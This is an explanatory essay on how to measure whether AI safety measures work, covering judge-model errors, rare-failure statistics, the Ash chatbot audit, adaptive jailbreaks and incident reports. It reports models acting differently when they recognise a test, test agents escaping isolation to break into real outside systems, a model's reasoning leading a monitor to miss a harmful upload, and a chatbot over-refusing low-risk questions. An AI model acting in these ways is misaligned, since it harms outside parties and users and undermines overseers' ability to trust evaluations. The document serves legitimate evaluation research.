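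Asking the judge again doesn't solve this. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, the brief refusal still flipped 18.2%. A prompt telling the same model to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content reduced the figure to 1.7%.

A developer can guard against such errors by having people label a separate sample of answers from each version, without knowing which version wrote them. Using the same correction for both versions takes less labeling but is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on exam questions. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, this number was 0.09 for one judge on one model's answers and 0.38 for the same judge on another model's. With a divisor this small, applying a single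 correction to both models can turn a small mismatch into a large error. In one comparison, the shortcut gave the wrong model as the more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler could catch the mistake because the exam questions had known answers, but a developer comparing safety scores would usually have no such check.

### Rare failures and false alarms

The rarer a failure is, the more of a judge's flags are false. Take 100,000 conversations with a failure rate of 0.1%, and a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%:

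| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 95 |
| Acceptable | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, about 9%, are correct. A developer that reported the share of flagged conversations as its failure rate would overstate that rate elevenfold. For half of the flags to be correct, the judge's specificity would have to rise to about 99.9%. Improving its sensitivity would barely help. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, gives a more extreme example. For a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000, one false alarm per 13,000 tests reduces the share of positive results that are correct from 100% to 4.9%. Also lowering the sensitivity from 100% to 90% reduces that share only slightly further, to 4.5%.

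An attack can also look more successful than it is when it makes many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested several attacks on open-weight models, including one that tries up to 10,000 variations of the same request. People then labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and found that only 1,437 of them were. The attack with thousands of variations had appeared to be the most successful in one comparison, but it came last after correction for false alarms, because its many attempts had mostly given the judge more chances to make a mistake.

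The paper's title comes from another finding, that four other judges did little better than chance on these answers. Judges in general are probably more accurate than this suggests, because the sample left out every answer that the first judge rated safe, including the plain refusals that are easy to label. But agreement between judges didn't guarantee accuracy either, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

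For rare failures, people should read every flagged conversation, or a random sample if there are too many. In the phishing example, a judge with a specificity of 99% would flag about 12,000 of the 1.2 million conversations in each group, and fewer than 50 of those would contain a usable phishing message. A team can read that many, though the work is tedious.

The unflagged conversations are a bigger problem. In the table, they contain 5 failures among almost 99,000 conversations, so a random sample would probably contain none. Developers can instead mix known failures into the data and count how many the judge catches, though real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined agents that handle customers' transactions and found that a judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people had identified. In one batch, it reported no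 failures. The correction cannot estimate the true rate from a zero, so nobody can tell from the judge's result alone how many failures it missed.

### When testing cannot carry the claim

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even a twofold update takes 138,629 clean prompts. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the practical limit and concludes that developers should stop asking for larger tests of such failures and look for other evidence. The limit is debatable, since a computer can generate a million prompts overnight. It is much harder to make those prompts truly different from one another and to judge the answers accurately enough.

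Real use supplies more cases than any test. A company can count phishing messages in millions of real conversations because each message does limited harm, but successful biological attacks would do too much harm for it to wait and count them.

An alternative is to test each barrier separately. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and a filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous answers. If the two fail independently, 1 request in 100,000 gets through. Testing the model and the filter separately takes thousands of cases, compared with 300,000 for the whole system. But a request that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the filter. If the filter misses 20% of the dangerous answers the model gives, 1 request in 5,000 gets through. The developer should therefore test the filter on those answers rather than on a standard set.

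Another option is to extrapolate from the test prompts to a much larger set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, even if that chance is tiny, then projects how likely the most dangerous prompts in the larger set would be to produce it. This uses more information than a count of failures, but it relies on the test prompts resembling future ones and on the pattern continuing beyond the range anyone has checked.

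Evaluators can also combine a test that found no failures with what they already know, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends for medical data. An agent without access to a payment system can't transfer money, whatever its failure rate on prompts. If novices with an unguarded model do no better at a dangerous task than novices without a model, and the study was large enough to detect a difference, a rare failure of the safeguards matters less. Such evidence rarely gives a precise probability, so developers should explain how much their conclusion depends on it.

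The table uses the rule of three for tests that find no failures. For tests of whether a measure halves the failure rate, it uses the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change. It assumes that cases are independent and labels are accurate, so real tests will need more cases.

| Suspected failure rate | Clean cases needed to rule it out | Cases per version needed to detect a halving | Handling the judge's errors | What can support the claim |
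|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (1% or more) | 300 at a rate of 1% | 4,700 at 1% | People label a sample from each version, and the developer corrects both rates | A test with varied, realistic prompts |
| Uncommon (0.01% to 1%) | 3,000 at 0.1% | 47,000 at 0.1% | People read the flags, and planted failures show how many the judge misses | A very large test or a sample of real traffic; after a small clean test, only the upper bound |
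| Very rare (below 0.01%) | 300,000 at 0.001% | 4.7 million at 0.001% | The judge only selects cases for people to read | Counts from real use if each failure does limited harm; otherwise tests of separate barriers, red-teaming checked on a positive control, uplift studies and limits on access |

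## Checking that a result from testing holds in real use

Even if the phishing filter halves the number of usable phishing messages in a large test with accurate labels, that gain can shrink or disappear after launch. Real users may write differently from the people who wrote the test prompts, and the model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. Criminals may also learn to get around the filter or move to another system.

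### When users differ from test prompts

A failure rate depends on both the model and the mix of requests it receives. To get the overall rate, an evaluator multiplies each request type's share of the total by that type's failure rate, then adds the results.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to respond better to people in crisis. In its test, half the prompts mention suicide openly and half only hint at it. The training cuts the failure rate on open mentions from 20% to 2%, but the rate on hints stays at 10%. The overall failure rate in the test falls from 15% to 6%. If 95% of real users in crisis only hint at suicide, the failure rate in real use falls from 10.5% to 9.6%. The developer would announce a 60% reduction in failures, but the reduction in real use would be about 9%.

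People can check whether a gain in testing holds in real use by labeling random samples of real conversations with the measure and without it, using the same definition of failure as in the test. If the two failure rates are about equal, the gain has not carried over.

### The audit of Ash

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. Ash has two safeguards. Its conversational model is trained to notice suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to offer crisis resources, such as a hotline number. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk.

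The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let them use the data. A judge model, which they had refined against psychologists' ratings, checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. A September conversation counted as flagged if at least one of the four checks flagged it, while a December conversation needed at least three.

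When the classifier had also detected the risk, the user had seen the banner, so the researchers did not examine the conversation further. Two clinical psychologists read the remaining flagged conversations, and a third settled the few disagreements.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had also detected the risk | 300 | 156 |
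| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed risk, but no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three misses concerned self-harm. One user's last message was just "SH". Another user promised Ash they would contact somebody, but Ash didn't give them a phone number. In the third case, Ash mentioned no crisis resources while calming a user who wanted to self-harm. The three misses are 0.015% of all the conversations, or 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged.

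Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash on published tests. It directly answered 11.3% of 30 questions about suicide, which they count as failures. On ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, it produced harmful content in 0.4% of answers, and in 10% when the tester added that the request was for a presentation. They conclude that failure rates in such tests are far higher than in real use.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the published tests and the audit differ in too many ways. The tests ran the conversational model alone, while real users had both the model and the classifier. The tests counted direct or harmful answers, while the audit counted missing crisis resources, so a conversation with both a hotline number and dangerous advice would have passed the audit. Every test prompt also concerned a sensitive subject, unlike most real conversations.

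Some direct answers are appropriate. For example, one of the 30 questions is how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. Ash directly answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, which looks more like excessive caution than safety. A fair comparison would require running the complete system on the test prompts and applying the same definition of failure to both sets of answers.

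The 0.38% is also too low as a failure rate. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800 flagged conversations, so Ash had nothing to miss there. Without those, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%. Even this is too low if some of the 456 conversations where the classifier had fired contained no real risk, and no psychologist read those conversations. If only half of them contained one, the rate would be about 1%.

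No psychologist read the 19,200 conversations that the judge left unflagged, so Stamatis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, which the classifier missed but Ash's conversational model recognised. If the judge and both of these systems had missed it, the conversation would have counted as safe. Having psychologists read a random sample of unflagged conversations would help, but even if they found no misses in 1,000, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 58 misses among the 19,200.

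The stricter threshold in December makes it impossible to tell whether Ash improved. A conversation like the one with "SH" in its last message might well get only one flag out of four, and nobody would have read it in December.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, so people with a stake in the result helped choose the threshold and the definition of failure. The paper also calls the three misses "edge cases". The affiliation is no reason to dismiss the counts, and the team published its procedure and the judge's instructions, which is more than many vendors do. An outside team could repeat the review on a new sample that includes unflagged conversations.

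Showing someone crisis resources is also different from helping them. The user in the third case later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after talking to Ash, yet the audit counts that conversation as a failure. It would count a conversation as a success even if the user ignored the banner and got worse. Stamatis and colleagues say that studies of users' health and of false alarms are still needed.

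The audit supports the narrower claim that Ash usually offers crisis resources when a risk is plain enough for the judge to notice, and that its two safeguards work better together than the classifier does alone. The classifier missed 80 of the confirmed cases, but the conversational model offered resources in 77 of those 80.

### When the model recognises a test

Developers' recent reports describe more evaluation awareness, their term for signs that a model has identified its situation as a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more of these signs than in GPT-6 Astra. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also shows a marked increase, and Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* finds mixed evidence on how much this awareness affects the results.

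Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in the model's internal activity as well as in its text. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it linked this recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures come from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, who objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

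This matters for judging a safety measure because awareness can change between the two versions a developer compares. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 30% of tests, its measured failure rate is

0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 20% = 15.5%

If an update raises the share of tests that the model recognizes as tests to 70% and changes nothing else, the measured failure rate falls to 9.5%. The developer sees failures drop by more than a third, but the failure rate is still 20% for users whose requests the model never mistakes for tests.

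Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings they met during a task. The researchers compared a safety test with roughly similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

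Success seems to have depended more on what a model thought the test was about than on whether it noticed the test. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. A developer could therefore raise the score by making the test's purpose more obvious. The researchers caution that they matched test and real cases only approximately and studied only six models.

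Developers with access to real tasks can make the same comparison with a measure on and off. If the measure improves the test results but not the results on matched real tasks, the gain was confined to the test. Outsiders can at least run the same task with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut:

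| | Fable 5.1 took the shortcut | Fable 5.2 took the shortcut | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| Prompt with a line saying that this is a test of behaviour | 53% | 7% | 87% |

The newer of these two Anthropic models did better on both prompts, but the line more than doubled the apparent improvement. The result comes from a few days' work on one rather artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

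A model can behave differently in tests without mentioning that it is being tested, so checking for such mentions isn't enough. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to follow a harmless coding habit more often in test-like situations. They then removed every mention of testing they could find in the models' reasoning. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another.

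### When attackers adapt

Unlike a fixed list of test prompts, an attacker can adapt to a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, therefore measures how long its experts need to find a general bypass. A general bypass is an attack that works for many kinds of forbidden request and gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

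AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a general bypass for requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on the other, about 40 times as long. AISI has found such a bypass in every system it has tested.

The 40-fold difference is good evidence that some safeguards became much harder to beat. An attacker who gives up after an hour would probably fail against the stronger system, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. General progress in AI probably doesn't explain the difference, because in data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

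The figure compares only two systems, so a lucky idea or an unusually skilled tester could account for part of the gap. It also comes from one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found bypasses much faster for other kinds of request, for some other companies' systems and for open-weight models. AISI also warns that a model's compliance with a request may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too advanced for a novice to use.

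Expert time measures how much work it takes to find the first bypass, but anyone who gets a copy can use it without the seven hours of work. Human hours will also become a worse measure as attackers automate. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds general bypasses in the best-defended systems.

How quickly the developer repairs a bypass matters as well. Suppose attackers work around the clock and start looking for a new bypass as soon as the developer has closed the last one. They have a working bypass for this share of the time:

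repair time / (search time + repair time)

If each repair takes three days, this share is 99.8% when the search takes 10 minutes and 91% when it takes seven hours. The 40-fold increase in search time achieves little by itself against such determined attackers. If the developer also cuts the repair time to six hours, the share falls to 46%.

An evaluator can check whether a safeguard still works after attackers adapt to it by repeating the attack test some months after launch, with new experts who have studied the safeguard and earlier attacks on it. If these experts need no more time to succeed than experts needed before the safeguard existed, it no longer slows attackers down.

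Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Developers of biological models often try to prevent misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study with several AISI researchers, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how long this protection lasts. They trained protein models with and without data on viruses. The models trained without it did worse on viral proteins but about as well on most tasks with other proteins.

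The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing data, which restored almost all of the lost performance at modest cost. AISI describes the safeguard as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable". A test on the day of release would have shown that it was effective and selective, but not that further training could undo it. For open-weight models, evaluators should therefore test again after retraining the model on a realistic attacker's budget. If the model then performs like an unfiltered one, the safeguard doesn't protect against attackers with that budget.

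Maiwald and colleagues studied one family of models, and they stress that they measured ability on viral proteins rather than the risk of harm. Undoing the filter took more resources as model size increased, so the filter might become a real obstacle in much larger models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier study of a general language model, found that filtering withstood a large amount of retraining. Developers can't assume that a durability result for one kind of model applies to another.

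### When harm moves to another system

When the people a safeguard stops go elsewhere, evaluators speak of displacement, which they can express as a share:

displaced share = rise in misuse elsewhere / fall in misuse on the protected system

Suppose the filter prevents 10,000 phishing messages a month on the company's chatbot, while three rivals together see 6,000 more a month than expected from their earlier trends. At least 60% of the misuse has moved elsewhere. The true share is probably higher, because nobody can count what criminals write with open-weight models on their own computers. If the share is close to 100%, the filter has protected the company's reputation but hardly reduced the number of people exposed to phishing.

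This calculation requires rivals to share their counts, which they rarely have a reason to do. A more practical check is to find out what people can achieve with the systems still open to them. If they do as well as they would with the protected system, restricting it no longer prevents harm.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind for biological AI tools. Some developers publish descriptions of their tools but withhold the tools themselves, partly to prevent misuse. Researchers from AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio asked AI coding agents to rebuild three tools from their published descriptions. The best agents matched or exceeded the originals' scores on selected functions of the two simpler tools, but no agent clearly reproduced the most complex one.

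One agent scored about as well as the most complex tool, but mostly by looking up known structures instead of building a working substitute. Anyone who relied on the score would have concluded that restricting access to that tool was already pointless.

The study shows that withholding a tool doesn't always keep its functions out of reach, but it doesn't measure how much misuse a restriction still prevents. The researchers supplied the training data, which a real attacker would have to find. Two of the tools were already public, so the agents may have memorized parts of their code. Each score covered only part of what the original tool can do.

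Restricting a model sometimes mainly delays when attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere. In 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A few months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix weaknesses in their software, but a developer that restricts a model should describe the benefit as a delay and check whether it still holds whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out.

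## Using incident and misuse reports as evidence

Tests contain only the situations that their designers thought of. Reports of incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or did something its safeguards should have prevented, can reveal others. For example, before Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking exercises, Anthropic had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution among the permitted targets. Incident reports also show how quickly staff and victims noticed the problem and what they did next, which no list of prompts can measure. The reports are much weaker evidence of whether a system is becoming safer.

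### Why raw counts mislead

People can record only the incidents they find:

recorded incidents = true incidents × share detected

Suppose a company records 40 incidents one year and 100 the next. If it detected 20% of all incidents in the first year and 80% in the second, the true number fell from 200 to 125:

40 / 0.20 = 200

100 / 0.80 = 125

Recorded incidents can more than double from one year to the next while actual incidents fall by 37.5%, if a larger share of them is recorded. If people also used the system twice as much in the second year, incidents per use would have fallen by almost 70%. A company that cuts its monitoring team will record fewer incidents even if just as many occur. A new legal duty to report incidents can raise the count without any change in safety.

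A company can't easily know what share of incidents it detects, but it can estimate this by comparing two independent ways of finding them, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Say its monitors find 60 incidents, users report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitors caught two thirds of the incidents that users reported. If they caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 90 in total. That total will be too low if conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists, as they probably do.

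A usable count comes with six further pieces of information. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests supplies most of them:

| Item | Why it matters | Anthropic's review |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A broader definition raises the count | Unauthorised access to a real outside system; excludes a separate case in AISI's own tests |
| Denominator | More runs give more chances to fail | About 141,000 test runs at first, then 481 million transcripts of many kinds |
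| Severity | One theft of data matters more than ten harmless attempts | The wider search looked for cases at least as severe as those already known |
| Detection method | People who search harder find more | A search of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Delay until discovery | Recent months look safer while their incidents are still undiscovered | About three months for the earliest incident in the July report, about seven for one found later |
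| Near misses | They are more common than harm and can precede it | Models used "various" flaws in test environments without harming outside systems; no number |

An incident rate depends heavily on the denominator. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 23,500. Including the incident that Anthropic found later, there were seven in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million, but many of those transcripts are of tasks unrelated to hacking. The most useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which a model had internet access by mistake, which would give a higher rate than either.

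The wider search found all four known incidents again. This is a sensible check on the method, but a search that finds only half of all incidents would still pass it about one time in 16.

### Developers' misuse reports

AI companies also publish reports on people they have caught using their models for fraud, propaganda or hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks since February 2024. Nobody knows how many networks there were in total, so this count can't show whether OpenAI caught most of them or 1%.

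The count also depends on who sends tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. If WhatsApp sends twice as many leads next year, OpenAI will probably ban more scammers even if the number of scammers hasn't grown. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company picked the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so the number of published cases doesn't indicate a trend.

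Reports of investigated networks and banned accounts describe a developer's activities and outputs, but a ban reduces harm only if the people behind the account then do less damage. To show that bans have this effect, a developer could publish the time from the first misuse to the ban, the share of banned actors who return, and an estimate of the harm prevented.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) contains none of these figures, or even the number of accounts banned. It covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote posts criticising American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI rates the operations Category One, the lowest level on a scale of how far influence operations spread, but this rating doesn't measure the effect of the bans. Most of the posts got little or no response, so the bans probably prevented little harm unless the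 operations were about to become more successful.

Readers can sometimes estimate the time to detection themselves. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that an Iranian operation had placed with real news outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operation may therefore have run for more than a year before OpenAI stopped it. In the same announcement, OpenAI rated a Russian operation Category Five, its first at that level. The rating could mean that influence operations are getting more effective or that investigators are getting better at tracing their effects.

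The evidence on returning actors consists of individual cases. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that one influence operation, probably Russian, had come back. In the Cambodian case, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the company banned accounts and blocked new registrations. Blocking registrations is a reasonable precaution, but only a count of later returns would show whether it worked.

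Harm prevented is the hardest figure to estimate. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the company describes a romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It based this on the scammers' own messages and could not verify it. Even an accurate figure would describe the harm before the ban. The harm prevented is roughly

victims per month × months the scam would have continued × share of the harm that the ban removed

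If the scam would have claimed 300 victims a month for another six months, a ban that halved the harm would have spared 900 people. If the scammers moved to another model and lost only a tenth of their victims, the ban would have spared 180. OpenAI estimated only the number of victims a month, not how long the scam would have continued or what share of the harm the ban prevented.

The last factor can be close to zero. In the same report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

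Such internal reports are weak evidence because their writers want to impress their superiors. CNA reports that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. But OpenAI could confirm some of the operators' influence. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they claimed to have tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a divisive Ukrainian nationalist. A local outlet reported one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to news of it.

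A partner company could supply better evidence. For example, WhatsApp could count messages from a scam network before and after OpenAI banned it. It could then compare the change with the change in similar networks that OpenAI had not yet banned. If the scammers had switched to another model, the number of messages would hardly fall.

### Agents that reached real systems during tests

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had believed that their hacking tests were isolated from real outside systems before the break-ins of 2026.

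OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found out that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

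OpenAI took eight days to detect the Hugging Face break-in and had missed earlier chances to prevent it. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access and use an improvised message board. In early July, agents caused an outage, and the security team closed some gaps before tests resumed, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In June, OpenAI would have counted no known break-ins at outside companies, but counting near misses could have alerted it to the problem.

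OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack, but not the warnings in May or OpenAI's detection of the problem on 19 July.

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts. In a letter to the company, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the search began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's systems would ever have caught the break-ins. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found that it had overlooked some transcripts of runs with internet access. They included a fourth incident, which had happened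 in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Incidents can also show where the risk is concentrated. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents may have just spent longer on the unsolved tasks, but the pattern is strong enough to act on. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they give it to a model.

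### What the companies did and what they showed

Most of what the two companies announced in August was activity or output:

| Response | Company | Type | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused some training or testing | Both | Activity | None, beyond removing the risk from the paused work |
| Moved staff to safety and security | OpenAI | Activity | None given |
| Required monitoring of reasoning when its more capable models use tools in training or tests | OpenAI | Output | In a check on the July incident, an alert more than a day before the break-in |
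| Told staff to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | OpenAI | Output | None given |
| Deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment | Anthropic | Output | "Reliably" catches the behaviour from its incidents, without a rate |
| Asked outside testers to follow new safety rules | Anthropic | Output | None given |

Anthropic had begun moving engineers to security work in April, before it knew about any of the incidents, so the table leaves that out.

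OpenAI's check of its monitor is encouraging, but OpenAI had used hindsight during the investigation to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. The monitor may do worse on an unfamiliar incident. An early alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had failed to act on what its team saw in May.

OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. This figure compares the test set-up with protections customers already had, so it isn't evidence about the new measures. OpenAI also doesn't give a baseline for it.

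Anthropic reported that one of its new monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. In Anthropic's simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a difference between models, so it can't show that the new classifier or the rules for testers work. Anthropic doesn't know which change in training caused it.

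Drills would provide much better evidence. A company could plant 100 simulated escape attempts among its ordinary test runs, without telling the staff on duty, and report how many they stopped and how quickly. It could also publish the number of near misses per 10,000 runs before and after the changes. OpenAI says it is investing in continuous simulated attacks on its test environments, which could produce these figures.

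### One incident and a quiet period

A single incident proves that a safeguard can fail. One breach of a test environment, for example, shows that it was not reliably isolated. But one incident is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. If a company observes one failure in 10,000 independent runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

Even that range is too precise for most real incidents. People often start counting because something has gone wrong, which makes the rate look too high. Runs also may not be independent. At OpenAI, the agents shared discoveries and influenced one another, so a hundred agents that joined the same attack would not count as a hundred independent failures.

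A quiet period after a fix is also weaker evidence than it seems. If incidents happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

e^(−*rt*)

A company that averages two incidents a year has a 61% chance of going three months without one, even if its fix did nothing. By the rule of three, it needs 18 months without an incident to rule out the old rate with about 95% confidence. Months when testing is paused don't count towards the 18, so counting runs is better than counting months.

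The company must also be able to notice an incident. Anthropic's models attacked real systems in January and April 2026, but the company didn't know of any break-ins until late July. If two incidents happen each year but the company detects only half of them, it needs three years without a recorded incident, rather than 18 months, to rule out that rate. A safeguard may also not have been on during a period without incidents. Anthropic's contractor chats ran without bioweapon filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web, so the absence of known harm from those chats is no evidence that the filters worked.

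## A worked case: ChatGPT and users in crisis

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the main account of this work, and was published on 27 October with an addendum to GPT-5's system card. Unlike OpenAI's post of May 2026, these documents give starting rates for the automated tests, so a reader can apply the whole procedure to the update.

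The update concerned three areas: psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, which OpenAI labels "mental health"; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, where a user becomes attached to the chatbot and neglects relationships with other people.

### What OpenAI did

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated responses, analysed the model's behaviour or gave general advice. OpenAI counts anyone who did at least one of these things, so the number doesn't show how much clinical judgement went into the training. Staff also refined "taxonomies", detailed guides to what good and bad responses look like, and used them to retrain the model. All of this describes the work that was done, and doesn't show whether the model's responses improved.

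The outputs were the new default model, wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks, and a system that moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI doesn't say what share of sensitive conversations the new model handled. That share matters because some users could choose an older model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had brought back GPT-4o for paying users in August, after complaints that GPT-5 had lost the rapport they had built up. The people most attached to a chatbot were probably among those who switched back, so the update would have reached them only if the rerouting worked.

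OpenAI did not publish a target or say what result would have meant the measure had failed. It counts any response that does not "fully comply" with its taxonomies as a failure. That could include an answer that confirms a delusion, but also a kind and sensible one that leaves out a recommended step. OpenAI shows two good answers but no failed ones, so readers can't tell which kind of failure became rarer.

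### Three measurements of the same update

OpenAI measured the update with automated tests, with estimates from production traffic and with ratings by clinicians. The fall in failures in the automated tests is calculated here from the published scores:

| | Mental health | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests: compliant responses | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
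| Automated tests: fall in failures | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Production traffic: estimated fall in failures | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Clinicians: fall in undesired responses | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |
| Baseline for the automated tests and traffic | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 15 August |
| Baseline for the clinicians | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

For mental health, a reader could quote a fall of 89%, 65% or 39%, and all three figures would be accurate.

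One reason for the gap is that OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, as it explains in the addendum. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it exaggerates progress. Suppose two models each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 prompts, and 500 of those failures are shared. On a test made from the first model's failures, the second model fails half as often as the first, although the two are equally good overall. OpenAI warns that the error rates in these tests don't represent average traffic, and the same caution applies to the size of the improvement.

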